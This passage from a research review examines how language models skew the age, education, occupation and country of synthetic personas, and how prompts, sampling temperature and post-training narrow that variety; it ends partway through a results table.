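Amidei et al. and Veenhuizen and O'Malley used the same version of GPT-3.5, so their results can be compared directly. When the request was for the person behind a questionnaire, the average age was around 30. When it was for a British patient, 91% of the people were 35 or older. The difference most likely comes from the requests and the questionnaire answers that one of them included, so even one model has no single default age. Ages also vary between models, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini gave patients different ages in response to the same request.

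Other medical requests also produce people around 40. *Assessing Large Language Model Performance Related to Aging in Genetic Conditions* examined short case descriptions that models wrote about people with genetic conditions. For conditions that appear only in adulthood, the adult patients averaged 40 to 44 years old, depending on the model and prompt. When the researchers asked for a child with one of these conditions, the models described a child, even though this contradicted the medical facts.

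GPT-4o wrote ten user personas for *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), with office jobs such as software engineer, product manager and chief executive. They were between 27 and 50, with an average age of 35.9. That average is somewhat higher than in the questionnaire study, but ten personas are too few to establish a difference. Doan and colleagues report an average of 39.6 for PersonaFactory's much larger set, which they describe as younger than a representative population.

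The subject of a story also affects the ages of its characters. In the study by Sojib and colleagues, the median age was 26 in stories about employment, career growth or saving for the future, and 38 in stories about new technology. Specifying an age group had a much larger effect. The median was 23 when the request included "a younger adult" and 72 when it included "an older adult". All but two of the younger characters were under 30, and most of the older ones were at least 70. Combining equal numbers of both would produce a set with an average age in the high forties but very few people of that age.

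Even the gender of a name can slightly change the age a model gives a person. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. They chose male and female names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them. For the same occupation, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger and had almost a year less experience. American census data show no such systematic difference between working women and men.

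This shift is small compared with the difference between questionnaire respondents and patients. But it distorts the joint distribution of age and sex, so checking each separately could miss it.

### A different personality at the same age

Amidei and colleagues also tested whether changing personality would alter the demographics. They edited the questionnaires to give everyone the maximum score for psychoticism, a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, and left the answers about other traits unchanged. In one published example, the edited person is unconcerned about debt, considers marriage outdated and is open to trying dangerous drugs. None of the edited answers mentioned gender, sexual orientation or a political party.

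The effect on some models was large. Among the people GPT-4o invented, the share who were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%, the share who were LGBTQ+ from 30% to 94%, and the share with progressive politics from 35% to 98%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's population went from 88% female to 97% non-binary. Gender and sexual orientation hardly changed with GPT-3.5, but its share of political centrists fell from 75% to 18%.

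Some of this could reflect real differences between people. For example, Amidei and colleagues cite research linking higher psychoticism to liberal views. But they know of no research linking psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and they are concerned that the models are reproducing a harmful stereotype. When they instead maximised neuroticism, which covers worry and changeable moods, the demographics generally shifted less.

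Age barely changed in either case. The paper gives no figures for age, but describes the differences between the original and edited populations as minimal. A designer who adds rule-breaking customers to a stress test could therefore change the set's gender and political mix without mentioning either, and still have hardly anyone over 60. Varying the personas' opinions may not widen the age range either. Greco and colleagues used every combination of ten cultural variables, and almost 99% of the personas were still in their thirties or forties. To get a realistic range of ages, the designer has to specify ages directly.

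## What education and jobs do they give them?

Researchers have measured the education of personas much less often than their ages. Many prompts, including those of Amidei and colleagues, call for a job but not an education level, so readers have to guess the education from the job. Most of the few direct counts show too many graduates.

### How many people have no degree

Most American adults do not have a bachelor's degree. The table combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 figures for everyone aged 25 and over.

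| Highest level of education | Share of US adults aged 25+ |
|---|---|
| Less than a high school diploma | 8.1% |
| High school diploma | 27.4% |
| Some college, no degree | 13.8% |
| Associate degree (usually two years) | 10.9% |
| Bachelor's degree | 24.3% |
| Master's, professional or doctoral degree | 15.4% |

The first four rows add up to 60%, or 141 million people. Older people are less likely to be graduates, so a persona set with nobody over 65 will tend to be slightly too educated. But leaving out everyone aged 65 and over raises the share of graduates only from 39.7% to 41.6%, which cannot explain a set in which nearly everyone has a degree.

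Graduates are also a minority among young adults in most rich countries. According to the OECD's *To what level have adults studied*, 29% of women and 22% of men aged 25 to 34 in its member countries have a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Another 19% of women and 13% of men have a master's, and 1% of each have a doctorate. About half of the women and nearly two-thirds of the men therefore have no bachelor's degree. Graduates are even less common among older people and in most poorer countries.

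### A high average and a missing group

A persona set can contain far too many graduates and still include people at every level of education. Suppose 800 of 1,000 American personas have at least a bachelor's degree, and the other 200 are spread across all the lower levels, including 20 people who never finished high school. If those 200 all had some college education instead, the share of graduates would still be 80%, but the set would have an education floor, with no personas to represent the 36% of American adults who never went to college.

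Reweighting can correct the proportions only in the set that includes every level. It gives each group $c$ a weight equal to its official share $p_c$ divided by its share of the personas $q_c$:

$$w_c=\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

People without a high school diploma are 8.1% of the population but only 2% of the personas, so each of the 20 personas in this group gets a weight of about four. Each college graduate gets a weight of about one half. If a group has no personas, its share of the personas, $q_c$, is zero and its weight is undefined. Song and Hong could weight the Korean personas this way because even the smallest of their 204 cells had 246 records.

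A designer can avoid the division by zero by merging everyone below a bachelor's degree into one group. The weights can then be calculated, but personas with some college education represent people who left school at 16. If an assistant for benefit claims uses sentences that people who read poorly cannot follow, a test with these personas will probably miss the problem, however the personas are weighted.

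A low minimum education level barely raises the total variation distance. The distance is only 0.08 for a set that leaves out everyone without a high school diploma but otherwise matches the population, compared with at least 0.60 for a set made up entirely of college graduates.

### A university's imaginary applicants

The clearest direct example comes from *Simulating User Diversity in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025). Ahmad, Hillmann and Möller built a chatbot that answers questions about the 147 study programmes at Technische Universität Berlin, then had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, each invent 100 prospective students to test it. Both models filled in the same template, which had four options for the desired degree: bachelor's, master's, exchange student or not sure. The researchers instructed the models to create diverse users who reflected a real-world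 distribution.

All 100 users generated by GPT-4o wanted a master's degree. Each request included a running tally of earlier users' attributes, so the prompt presumably showed that they had all wanted a master's. With o1, 33 users wanted a bachelor's degree, 44 a master's and 14 an exchange place, and 9 were unsure.

The template recorded the degree people wanted, not the education they had completed. Applicants for a master's degree normally have a bachelor's or are about to finish one. GPT-4o's set includes nobody applying straight from school, so in practice it has a minimum level of education. Many of its users were 22 to 24, which is consistent with this.

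The o1 set is more useful for finding faults in the chatbot, but its wider spread doesn't show that it resembles the university's real applicants. A model that keeps count can make the groups fairly even without any information about who applies. Ahmad and colleagues give an official breakdown by gender but not by degree. Of the users o1 invented, 45 were men, 45 were women and 10 had the gender "diverse", compared with 65.2%, 34.7% and 0.1% of the university's students. The total variation distance is 0.20. Applicants may differ somewhat from enrolled students, but hardly enough to explain a hundredfold difference in the smallest group.

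The researchers tested the chatbot with 57 of the users o1 generated, and it met all of the user's goals in 47 conversations (82%). That success rate applies to o1's mix of applicants, and nobody knows how it would change with the real mix.

### When education comes out better

Some requests produce much more realistic levels of education. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) used GPT and Gemini models to generate survey data for people in Colorado and Mississippi. It compared the results with real data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For education, the divergence was between 0.010 and 0.033 across the four combinations of model and state.

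If a set left out the 8.1% of Americans without a high school diploma but otherwise matched the population, its divergence would be about 0.029, using natural logarithms. Three of the four divergences were below 0.02, so those sets probably did include people with little schooling. Asking for a state's survey data may lead a model towards population statistics in a way that asking for a single character doesn't. But both models generated too few people without health insurance, so a good match on education did not extend to everything associated with poverty.

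Personas sampled from official data can also have the wrong education levels. In NVIDIA's Korean set, Bae found that the share with bachelor's degrees was 7.1 percentage points too high and the share with graduate degrees was 2.4 points too high.

Researchers can also introduce errors when they set the shares themselves. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulated population meant to resemble American Twitter users. In it, 10% have no formal education, 20% some high school, 20% some college, 20% a bachelor's degree, 15% a master's and 15% a doctorate. There is no category for people whose education ended with a high school diploma, the most common level among American adults. Twitter users may be better educated than the public, but that cannot explain a population with both 10% who have no formal education and 15% who have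 doctorates. Checking only for an education floor would miss this problem because the gap is in the middle of the range.

### Elite universities in 2024

An earlier study, *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities* (Ranjan and Gupta, 2024), examined university prestige rather than level of education. It used GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to write 432 profiles of engineers and product managers at Microsoft, Meta and Google. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard came up 72 times per 100 profiles, compared with 8.6 times per 100 employees in the same roles on LinkedIn.

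The 72% figure counts mentions of these universities rather than people, so someone with degrees from both Berkeley and Stanford counts twice. GPT-3.5 produced 168 mentions in 144 profiles, Claude 105 and Gemini 40. Even Gemini's rate was about three times the LinkedIn figure. But developers have long since replaced all three models. The prompts also asked for a university, so the study cannot show whether the models would otherwise have included people without a degree.

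### Too many professionals, too few labourers

The evidence on jobs is better. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek invent participants for simulated group chats. The prompt asked for ordinary, common and diverse people who reflected real social distributions. Another model sorted their occupations into the International Labour Organization's (ILO) major groups, and the researchers compared the shares with the ILO's estimates for the world's workers in 2023.

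Farming, forestry, fishing and elementary jobs, such as cleaning and labouring, account for 40.2% of the world's workers. Among the invented people, the share ranged from 0.7% for DeepSeek Chat to 6.4% for InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. Professionals, a group that includes teachers, doctors and engineers, are 10.4% of real workers but were 26.6% to 62.2% of the invented people. The share of managers was as high as 13.5% with one model, compared with 3.5% of real workers.

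Sorting errors can't explain this. The sorting model agreed with a human on 83 of 100 roles, and even if every disagreement were a farmer or labourer that the model had misclassified, the highest share would be only about 23%.

The comparison with the whole world is less fair. If most of the personas live in rich countries, where few people farm, part of the gap comes from where they live rather than from the jobs they have there. One published example is a 34-year-old marketing coordinator in the suburbs of a mid-sized city. Professionals make up 26.6% of DeepSeek Reasoner's personas, which would be unremarkable in some rich countries, but Llama 4's 62.2% would be far too high anywhere. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

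Some models also give many personas the same few jobs. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), "teacher" and "graphic designer" were among the five most common occupations for almost every demographic group in texts from three models. One of the models, GPT-4o mini, made 54% of the men teachers and 33% of the women social workers. The ten office workers that GPT-4o generated in *The Impostor is Among Us*, however, each had a different job.

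### Guessing a degree from a job

Many real people in jobs like these are not graduates, so the personas' jobs alone do not show that nearly all of them are. According to the US Census Bureau (2025), 76.5% of people in professional and related occupations had at least a bachelor's degree in 2024, as did 64.2% of those in management, business and finance. In technology, about half of computer support specialists and 29% of programmers have no bachelor's degree, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At rates like these, roughly three of the ten GPT-4o personas would not be graduates.

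However, these rates describe real workers, and a model may not follow them. It could give every programmer a degree, or give degrees to cleaners and drivers as well. Persona sets can also weaken the link between field of study and occupation, as Bae found in the Korean data. The jobs in a set can suggest that its education levels are skewed, but confirming this requires checking those levels directly.

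Counting jobs also leaves out everyone who doesn't have one. In the United States, 36% of people aged 25 and over are neither working nor looking for work. The figure is 28% for those with at least a bachelor's degree and 53% for those without a high school diploma. A table of current jobs would therefore miss more than half of the least educated group, even in a representative persona set.

Bae's audit is one of the few to compare people in and out of the workforce. Among Korean personas aged 60 and over, 44% of men and 28% of women were in the labour force, compared with 58% and 41% in the official figures. The set has too many older people outside the labour force, even though models tend to invent office workers.

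The same data includes tens of thousands of machine operators and labourers but almost no farmers. When job titles were sorted automatically, 2,192 of the million personas were classified as workers in farming, forestry and fishing. In a version that Bae partly reviewed by hand, the count was 104. Scaled up to Korea's 44 million adults, even the higher count would be fewer than 100,000 people, a small fraction of the real number.

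There is almost no direct evidence on how synthetic personas represent vocational training or low literacy. Broad education categories hide trade qualifications. In the United States, 78.3% of installation, maintenance and repair workers have a high school diploma or an associate degree as their highest qualification, but so do many office clerks. A persona set could therefore match the official share of people without a bachelor's degree and still have no electricians or mechanics. Years of schooling are also only a rough guide to how well someone reads. A designer would have to make reading ability an attribute and count the personas at each level to find out whether a set includes people who struggle to read a letter from the bank.

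## Which countries do they place them in?

The countries where synthetic personas live may partly explain why so few of them are farmers, and they also affect what an evaluation can detect. Someone in Germany needs different advice about unemployment benefits than someone in Ohio. If nearly all the personas are American, a test won't reveal that an assistant gives everyone American rules.

In two published counts of synthetic personas by country, the United States has the most. Its share ranges from less than a fifth to more than four-fifths, depending on the model and the prompt.

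### Invented profiles and profiles from real posts

Li and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and ServiceNow compared invented users with two groups of real people. They invented the users with their simple baseline, in which a model wrote a fake profile from some examples at a temperature of 0.7.

The first group of real people were users of the social network Bluesky. A language model, gpt-oss-120B, read up to 100 posts by each user and noted what each post suggested about its author. It then removed duplicates and contradictions and wrote a short biography. One of the 826 resulting profiles describes a Sydney business owner who handles property transactions and also runs an Indian catering company. Another model checked 50 profiles and found support for 88.2% of the claims in the users' posts.

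The second group were the participants in PRISM, the survey that PersonaLens also draws on. The table gives the entropy of each attribute, with the effective number of categories in brackets.

| Attribute | Invented by a model | From Bluesky posts | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | 0.922 (1.9) | 3.605 (12.2) | 4.328 (20.1) |
| Country of residence | 1.156 (2.2) | 3.638 (12.4) | 3.766 (13.6) |
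| Age | 0.644 (1.6) | 2.129 (4.4) | 2.462 (5.5) |
| Education | 0.524 (1.4) | 2.210 (4.6) | 2.291 (4.9) |
| Employment | 0.319 (1.2) | 1.870 (3.7) | 2.279 (4.9) |
| Gender | 0.516 (1.4) | 1.196 (2.3) | 1.116 (2.2) |
| Marital status | 0.411 (1.3) | 1.401 (2.6) | 1.454 (2.7) |
| Religion | 0.397 (1.3) | 0.976 (2.0) | 1.547 (2.9) |
| Ethnicity | 1.549 (2.9) | 1.547 (2.9) | 1.822 (3.5) |
| English proficiency | 1.004 (2.0) | 1.963 (3.9) | 1.484 (2.8) |

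The effective numbers assume that the entropies are in bits (base-2 logarithms). PRISM's gender entropy of 1.116 supports this, because in bits it fits a sample with similar numbers of men and women and a few other people. With natural logarithms, even three gender groups of equal size would only reach 1.10.

An effective number of 1.9 means that the invented users' countries of birth are about as varied as if the users were split almost evenly between two countries. The set may well include more than two, because the entropy would be almost the same if 85% of the users came from one country and the rest were split evenly between four others.

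The invented users are as varied as the Bluesky users only in ethnicity. A set of Americans from many ethnic backgrounds would produce this pattern, and someone skimming their profiles could easily mistake them for an international group.

PRISM's participants were born in a wider range of countries than they live in, as you would expect if some of them had migrated to the same few places. The invented users don't show this pattern, so they may include few immigrants, although entropies alone aren't enough to tell.

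Some of the entries behind these figures are probably guesses, because a language model had to sort the biographies into categories and biographies often leave out basic facts. The Sydney profile, for instance, gives no age, gender or country of birth. The example profiles in the request could also have influenced the invented users' countries.

Neither group of real people is representative of the world. PRISM covers 75 countries, but its effective number of countries is 20 by birth and 14 by residence, so a few countries supply a large part of the sample. Bluesky is a single platform, and Li and colleagues warn that their profiles may over-represent its users. Even so, the invented users are far more concentrated by country than these two quite different groups of real people.

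### Would a better generator help?

Li and colleagues argue that the lack of diversity is inherent in synthetic generation, though the invented profiles came from a deliberately simple method and a more elaborate one might have produced more variety. They cite a test of two stronger sources of personas: DeepPersona, a system for writing detailed personas, and the American version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas.

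However, the test measured how well two small models predicted whether real users would like a Netflix title, not the demographics of the profiles. The researchers used each set of profiles to create training data for the models. The F1 score combines two kinds of accuracy and is 1 for perfect predictions.

| Source of profiles | Olmo3 7B | Gemma3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts | 0.437 | 0.456 |
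| Nemotron-Personas | 0.428 | 0.452 |
| DeepPersona | 0.377 | 0.434 |
| Simple invented profiles | 0.295 | 0.408 |
| No profiles or training | 0.012 | 0.388 |

Nemotron-Personas did almost as well as the Bluesky profiles, even though this version covers only the United States and so has zero entropy for country of residence. A set of profiles doesn't need to be international to score well on this test, so the results cannot show whether a stronger generator would spread people over more countries.

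### An early count based on names

The best-known figure on country comes from an older paper, *Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models* (2024). Salminen, Liu and colleagues had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 write 450 personas of people with addictions to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. Repeating the same request produced nearly identical personas, so they asked for lists of 30 brief personas and then had the model expand each one.

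Neither the requests nor the descriptions gave a country. The researchers used Name2GAN, a tool that guesses a person's demographics from their name, and it assigned 385 of the personas (85.6%) to the United States, 25 to the United Kingdom, 14 to Mexico and the remaining 26 to 12 other countries and territories. Although the set covers 15 countries and territories, its entropy is only 1.01 bits. This gives an effective number of 2.0, meaning the set is about as diverse as one split evenly between two countries. Both figures are very close to those for the newer invented profiles.

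This count is based on names. Someone called Sarah Miller could live in Leeds or Toronto, and an American with a Spanish surname could be counted as Mexican. The finding that GPT-4 mostly chose names typical of the United States is therefore more reliable than the exact share of Americans.

The focus on addiction could also have made the personas more American, since opioid addiction is a major problem in the United States. Salminen and colleagues report that the types of addiction did not differ significantly between American and other personas (p = 0.796), but this p-value contradicts their chi-squared statistic of 47.08 with four degrees of freedom, which would be highly significant.

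The personas were 37 years old on average, with a median of 35 and a range of 17 to 67. Social media addiction was most common among those aged 18 to 24, and alcohol addiction among those aged 55 to 64. Only one persona was 65 or over, although 11 were retired. The age range is wider than in many of the sets discussed earlier, perhaps because the model generated 30 personas in one list and could avoid repeating itself.

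In *When AI Writes Personas*, Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025) ran the same code with GPT-4o to study vocabulary. The descriptions used a wide range of words, and that range did not differ significantly by the persona's country. Varied wording is therefore a poor guide to whether the personas come from a variety of countries.

### Many countries in odd proportions

A request about cultural values produced a much wider spread of countries. Greco and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20B to give each of their personas a plausible country or region. The United States had the largest share, at 17.5% of personas, and the ten most common countries accounted for 59%. The effective number of countries was roughly 30, higher than among PRISM's participants.

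| Country | Share of personas |
|---|---|
| United States | 17.5% |
| Poland | 8.7% |
| Mexico | 6.1% |
| Germany | 5.5% |
| Netherlands | 4.4% |
| Sweden | 3.5% |
| India | 3.3% |
| Indonesia | 1.1% |
| China | 0.2% |
| Bangladesh | 0.1% |

The proportions are still very far from those of the world's population. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, but together they have less than 4% of the personas. That difference alone puts the total variation distance between the two distributions above 0.3. The set has about 15 times as many Swedes as Chinese people.

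Greco and colleagues wanted every combination of values, including rare ones, so they didn't intend their set to match the world's population. The share of personas from each country shows which countries the model treats as plausible for those combinations. Even so, an even spread of values seems unlikely to require so many Swedes and so few Chinese people.

The mix of countries also depends on the model. In repeat runs with the same values, Qwen3.5-9B produced a more European set and Llama 3.1 8B placed more people in North America. Qwen's developer is Chinese, so a model doesn't necessarily favour its developer's home country.

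Anyone who counts countries this way has to clean the data first. The model's answers include both "Czechia" and "Czech Republic", regions such as "Central Europe", and a few personas with a U.S. state, Indiana or Colorado, listed as their country. Counting each label as a separate country would make the set look more international than it is.

A program that learns from real records can still leave out countries that few people in those records come from. In PsyPost's *Intersectional hallucinations*, a researcher describes making synthetic copies of American census data with a generative adversarial network, a type of AI that is not a language model. The original data contained people from 40 countries, but one synthetic copy had only 31. The nine missing countries had very few people in the original, according to AIthropology Lab's *Sweden · When the infrequent disappears from the model*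 (2026), which identifies the underlying study as Ericka Johnson and Saghi Hajisharif's *The intersectional hallucinations of synthetic data*.

Johnson and Hajisharif restored the missing countries by adjusting their method, and they knew which ones to restore because they had the original records. When a language model invents personas from scratch, there are no original records to check against, so the designer has to decide in advance which countries should be present.

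### Where people live within a country

A persona set can have the right number of people from each country even if nearly all of them live in big cities. Researchers have measured this urban skew much less often than they have measured country, and some of the evidence is indirect.

Greco and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20B to answer as each of its personas and choose a continent, an urban or rural home and a level of education. About 79% of the personas in their published breakdown were urban. More than a third of the whole set lived in European cities and had a university-level education.

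| Continent | Share of personas | Rural share within continent |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 43% | 13% |
| North America | 27% | 35% |
| Asia | 20% | 22% |
| South America | 7% | 17% |
| Africa | 3% | 21% |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 6% |

Africa is much more rural than North America, but among these personas it is less rural. An evaluation of a farming or health service for rural Africa would have only 538 suitable personas out of more than 93,000. The model assigned the type of home after writing each persona, so some of these labels may be guesses where the description didn't mention the home.

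In an older experiment, Llama 2 repeated birthplaces in the biographies it wrote. It used three times as many different birthplaces after Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) trained it to make more varied random choices (*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*).

Personas built from official statistics can avoid this problem, at least for large regions such as the Korean provinces. NVIDIA's Korean records also name each person's district, but Song and Hong left districts out because the names don't correspond reliably to official codes. Personas could match the population by province and still include too few people from villages.

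The designer can also specify the region in the request, as Doan and colleagues do in PersonaFactory. In the prompt, they tell the model not to signal a nationality with clichés such as Soviet nostalgia. A benchmark whose foreign personas are caricatures would have response error even if its country shares were correct.

### How the language of the request changes the country

Most of these studies prompted models in English, which may itself steer them towards English-speaking countries. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested a related effect with four models from American developers and three from Chinese developers. They wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as taxes and freedom of religion, and used each one in English and in Mandarin Chinese.

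When told to give only one answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. All seven models shifted in the same direction. Without that instruction, the English responses often stayed general or compared several countries. Asking for a persona is more like asking for a single answer, because the invented person has to live in a particular country.

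The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of language. Wang and Suresh note that companies may add hidden instructions about location to the models they offer online. Legal questions also depend on the country in a way that requests for a character don't.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, looked at people, although real ones. They asked four models to name ten people in answer to each of 105 questions, such as which writers inspire them. They then measured the variety of nationalities, ethnicities and regions on a scale from 0 to 1. These are GPT-4o's results:

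| Method | Average variety |
|---|---|
| English only | 0.315 |
| English, asking for diversity | 0.370 |
| English, with cues such as "Chinese-speaking assistant" | 0.360 |
| English, Chinese and Japanese, with the same cues | 0.415 |

Translating the prompt seems to increase variety only if the prompt also describes the assistant as a speaker of that language. In preliminary tests, changing the language alone had no such effect. For legal questions, however, the language of the prompt was enough to change the country. A model has to choose a country to give a specific answer about unemployment insurance, but it can name the same famous writers in any language.

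Giving the assistant a name, a birthplace and a favourite food had little further effect in English. It raised GPT-4o's score from 0.360 to 0.378 but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 0.402 to 0.390. Wang and colleagues also found that Chinese names were more accurate when the prompt was in Chinese. In the version without these extra details, 92 of 105 names belonged to real people in the right profession when the prompt was in Chinese, compared with 77 of 105 when it was in English. Synthetic personas don't need to match real people, but a model that makes more mistakes about Chinese singers in English may also write less convincing Chinese personas in English.

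Neither study asked a model to invent people, so the size of the effect on personas is uncertain. If the designer used several languages, the mix of countries would depend on how many requests they chose to make in each one rather than on any real population. A request in Spanish would still leave the model to choose between Mexico, Peru and Spain.

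## Why does the skew arise?

A request for a persona nearly always leaves some traits unspecified, and the model fills them in. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one at random using those probabilities. The mix of ages, degrees and countries among the personas therefore depends on the probabilities, how the program draws from them, and which personas the designer keeps.

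### Likely text and likely people

Suppose someone asks a model to describe a banking app user, and it has written "Maria, aged" so far. The probabilities for the next token depend on how similar texts usually continue. They would match the ages of real bank customers only if the people who write such texts described each age group as often as it occurs among those customers. A marketing department that needs an example customer has no reason to do that, and will probably pick a busy young professional over an 81-year-old widow.

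The typical person in AI-generated text varies greatly with the kind of text. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models available in April 2026, using five versions of the request "write a story". About half of the stories contained a lighthouse, 48% contained a "keeper" and 27% had a character called Elias. Clockmakers, bakers and librarians were also common. The typical user persona, by contrast, is a software engineer or a product manager.

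Models also tend to fill gaps with pleasant details. Li and colleagues at Columbia University ran an automatic sentiment analysis on their personas and found that the text became more positive as a model wrote more of it. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common in the free-form descriptions, while words for hardship were rare. This could help explain why persona sets include so few people who are out of work or uninsured, although the analysis measured tone and did not count such people.

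The defaults can also persist when other parts of the request change a lot. When Amidei and colleagues pushed personality scores to their maximum, the invented people's ages, locations and occupations hardly changed.

### Repeated requests and temperature

Someone who sends the same request for a persona 1,000 times gets 1,000 draws from the same probabilities, because the model has no record of its earlier replies. If each persona has a 70% chance of being aged 45 to 49, about 700 of them will be in that range, and a larger set would have about the same proportion.

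Many designers also set the temperature below 1, which makes the probabilities more uneven before the draw. If $p_c$ is the model's original probability for option $c$, the program raises it to the power of 1 divided by the temperature $T$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$q_c=\frac{p_c^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

As an example, three groups have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The temperature is 0.7, as in the simple baseline whose invented users came from so few countries, so the power is 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

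| Group | Original probability | Raised to the power 1.43 | Share at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.371 | 57% |
| B | 30% | 0.179 | 28% |
| C | 20% | 0.100 | 15% |

The largest group gains seven percentage points, so the total variation distance from the original shares is 0.07. The effect is larger for combinations of attributes. If three unrelated attributes each had these shares, the most common combination would rise from 12.5% to 18.6% of personas, and the rarest would fall from 0.8% to 0.4%.

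Even so, a temperature of 0.7 cannot explain the worst gaps. Suppose a model's probabilities matched the invented population from the earlier distance example, in which 22% of adults are 65 or over. At a temperature of 0.7, 18% of the personas would still be 65 or over. If a set has no older people, the model must have given them a very low probability before the temperature was applied, or the designer must have excluded them.

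The calculation treats each attribute as a single token, which is roughly right for an age such as 34 but wrong for most jobs. For example, nurses might have a total probability of 40%, split equally between "nurse", "registered nurse" and "staff nurse", while teachers and drivers have 30% each and only one wording each. Sharpening the five wordings as separate options would reduce the share of nurses, the largest group, from 40% to 32%. In practice, sharpening acts on one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it, so an early choice of name or job can shift the age.

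Raising the temperature does not recover the missing people when the model's probabilities are extreme. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times, at a temperature of 1, to choose between three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It chose the first option 98% of the time. On some tasks, the top answer's score was more than 14 points ahead of the next on the logarithmic scale that models use. At temperature $T$, a lead of 14 gives odds of $e^{14/T}$ to one. Reducing those odds to 70:30 would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

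Jang and colleagues asked the same model for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. A designer who bans an overused name or job may likewise find that the model overuses a different one.

When asked to describe a requested distribution in a single reply, however, the model came within an average total variation distance of 0.03, compared with 0.52 when Jang and colleagues collected one draw per call. These tests used letters, numbers and coin flips, and the prompts specified the shares. If the result carries over to personas, a model could describe a country's age structure correctly and still make nearly all its personas 35 years old.

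### How training narrows the choice

Developers first train a base model to predict text from the web, books and other sources. This model can continue a text but is poor at following requests. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for, for example, solving a mathematics problem correctly.

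Several experiments have compared models before and after post-training to test whether it reduces variety. Jang and colleagues gave five sets of target shares to three base models and their post-trained versions, then measured the average total variation distance (TVD) between the targets and the models' choices.

| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
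| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For OLMo 2, whose developers publish every stage of training, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Not all additional training increases the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on a great deal of additional code, but not to follow instructions, scored 0.17, slightly lower than its base model.

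Base models are also inaccurate, and post-training occasionally helps. For a target of 70% and 30%, it reduced Llama's distance from 0.15 to 0.02. But the averages all moved in the same direction, including Mistral's. Mistral's published description mentions fine-tuning but no training on human preferences, so preference training is not the only cause.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested three versions of a newer model, Olmo 3, on 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics and stories. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each post-training stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

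| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety during fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning from only two other models. The Instruct version's fine-tuning examples came from more sources, and preference training removed more of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data, as well as the method, determines where the loss occurs. This could explain why other researchers attribute the loss to a different stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it.

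Their results also show that answers can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. In the Think version's stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final one, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Similarly, a set of personas can look varied because their hobbies differ, even though they all have the same age, education and country.

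The problem may be worse in larger models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that post-trained models wrote less varied stories than their base models and that, with most prompting methods, larger post-trained models varied less than smaller ones. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers are more varied than the real data they should match, and that fine-tuning on suitable data can correct both too little and too much variety.

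### A direct test on invented people

Unlike those experiments, an earlier one asked for personas. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. They sent the same request 10,000 times at temperature 1. GPT-4o produced only about 74 different cities and 38 different occupations.

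They then gave Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been through post-training, further training on this one request. A reply counted as good if it had the right format and bad otherwise. In fine-tuning, the model imitated good replies. In preference training, it learned from pairs of good and bad ones. They ran each method offline, on replies collected in advance, and online, on replies that the model wrote during training. They report unique values as a percentage of the valid replies, which gives these approximate counts:

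| Model | Valid replies | Different cities | Different occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10,000 | 74 | 38 |
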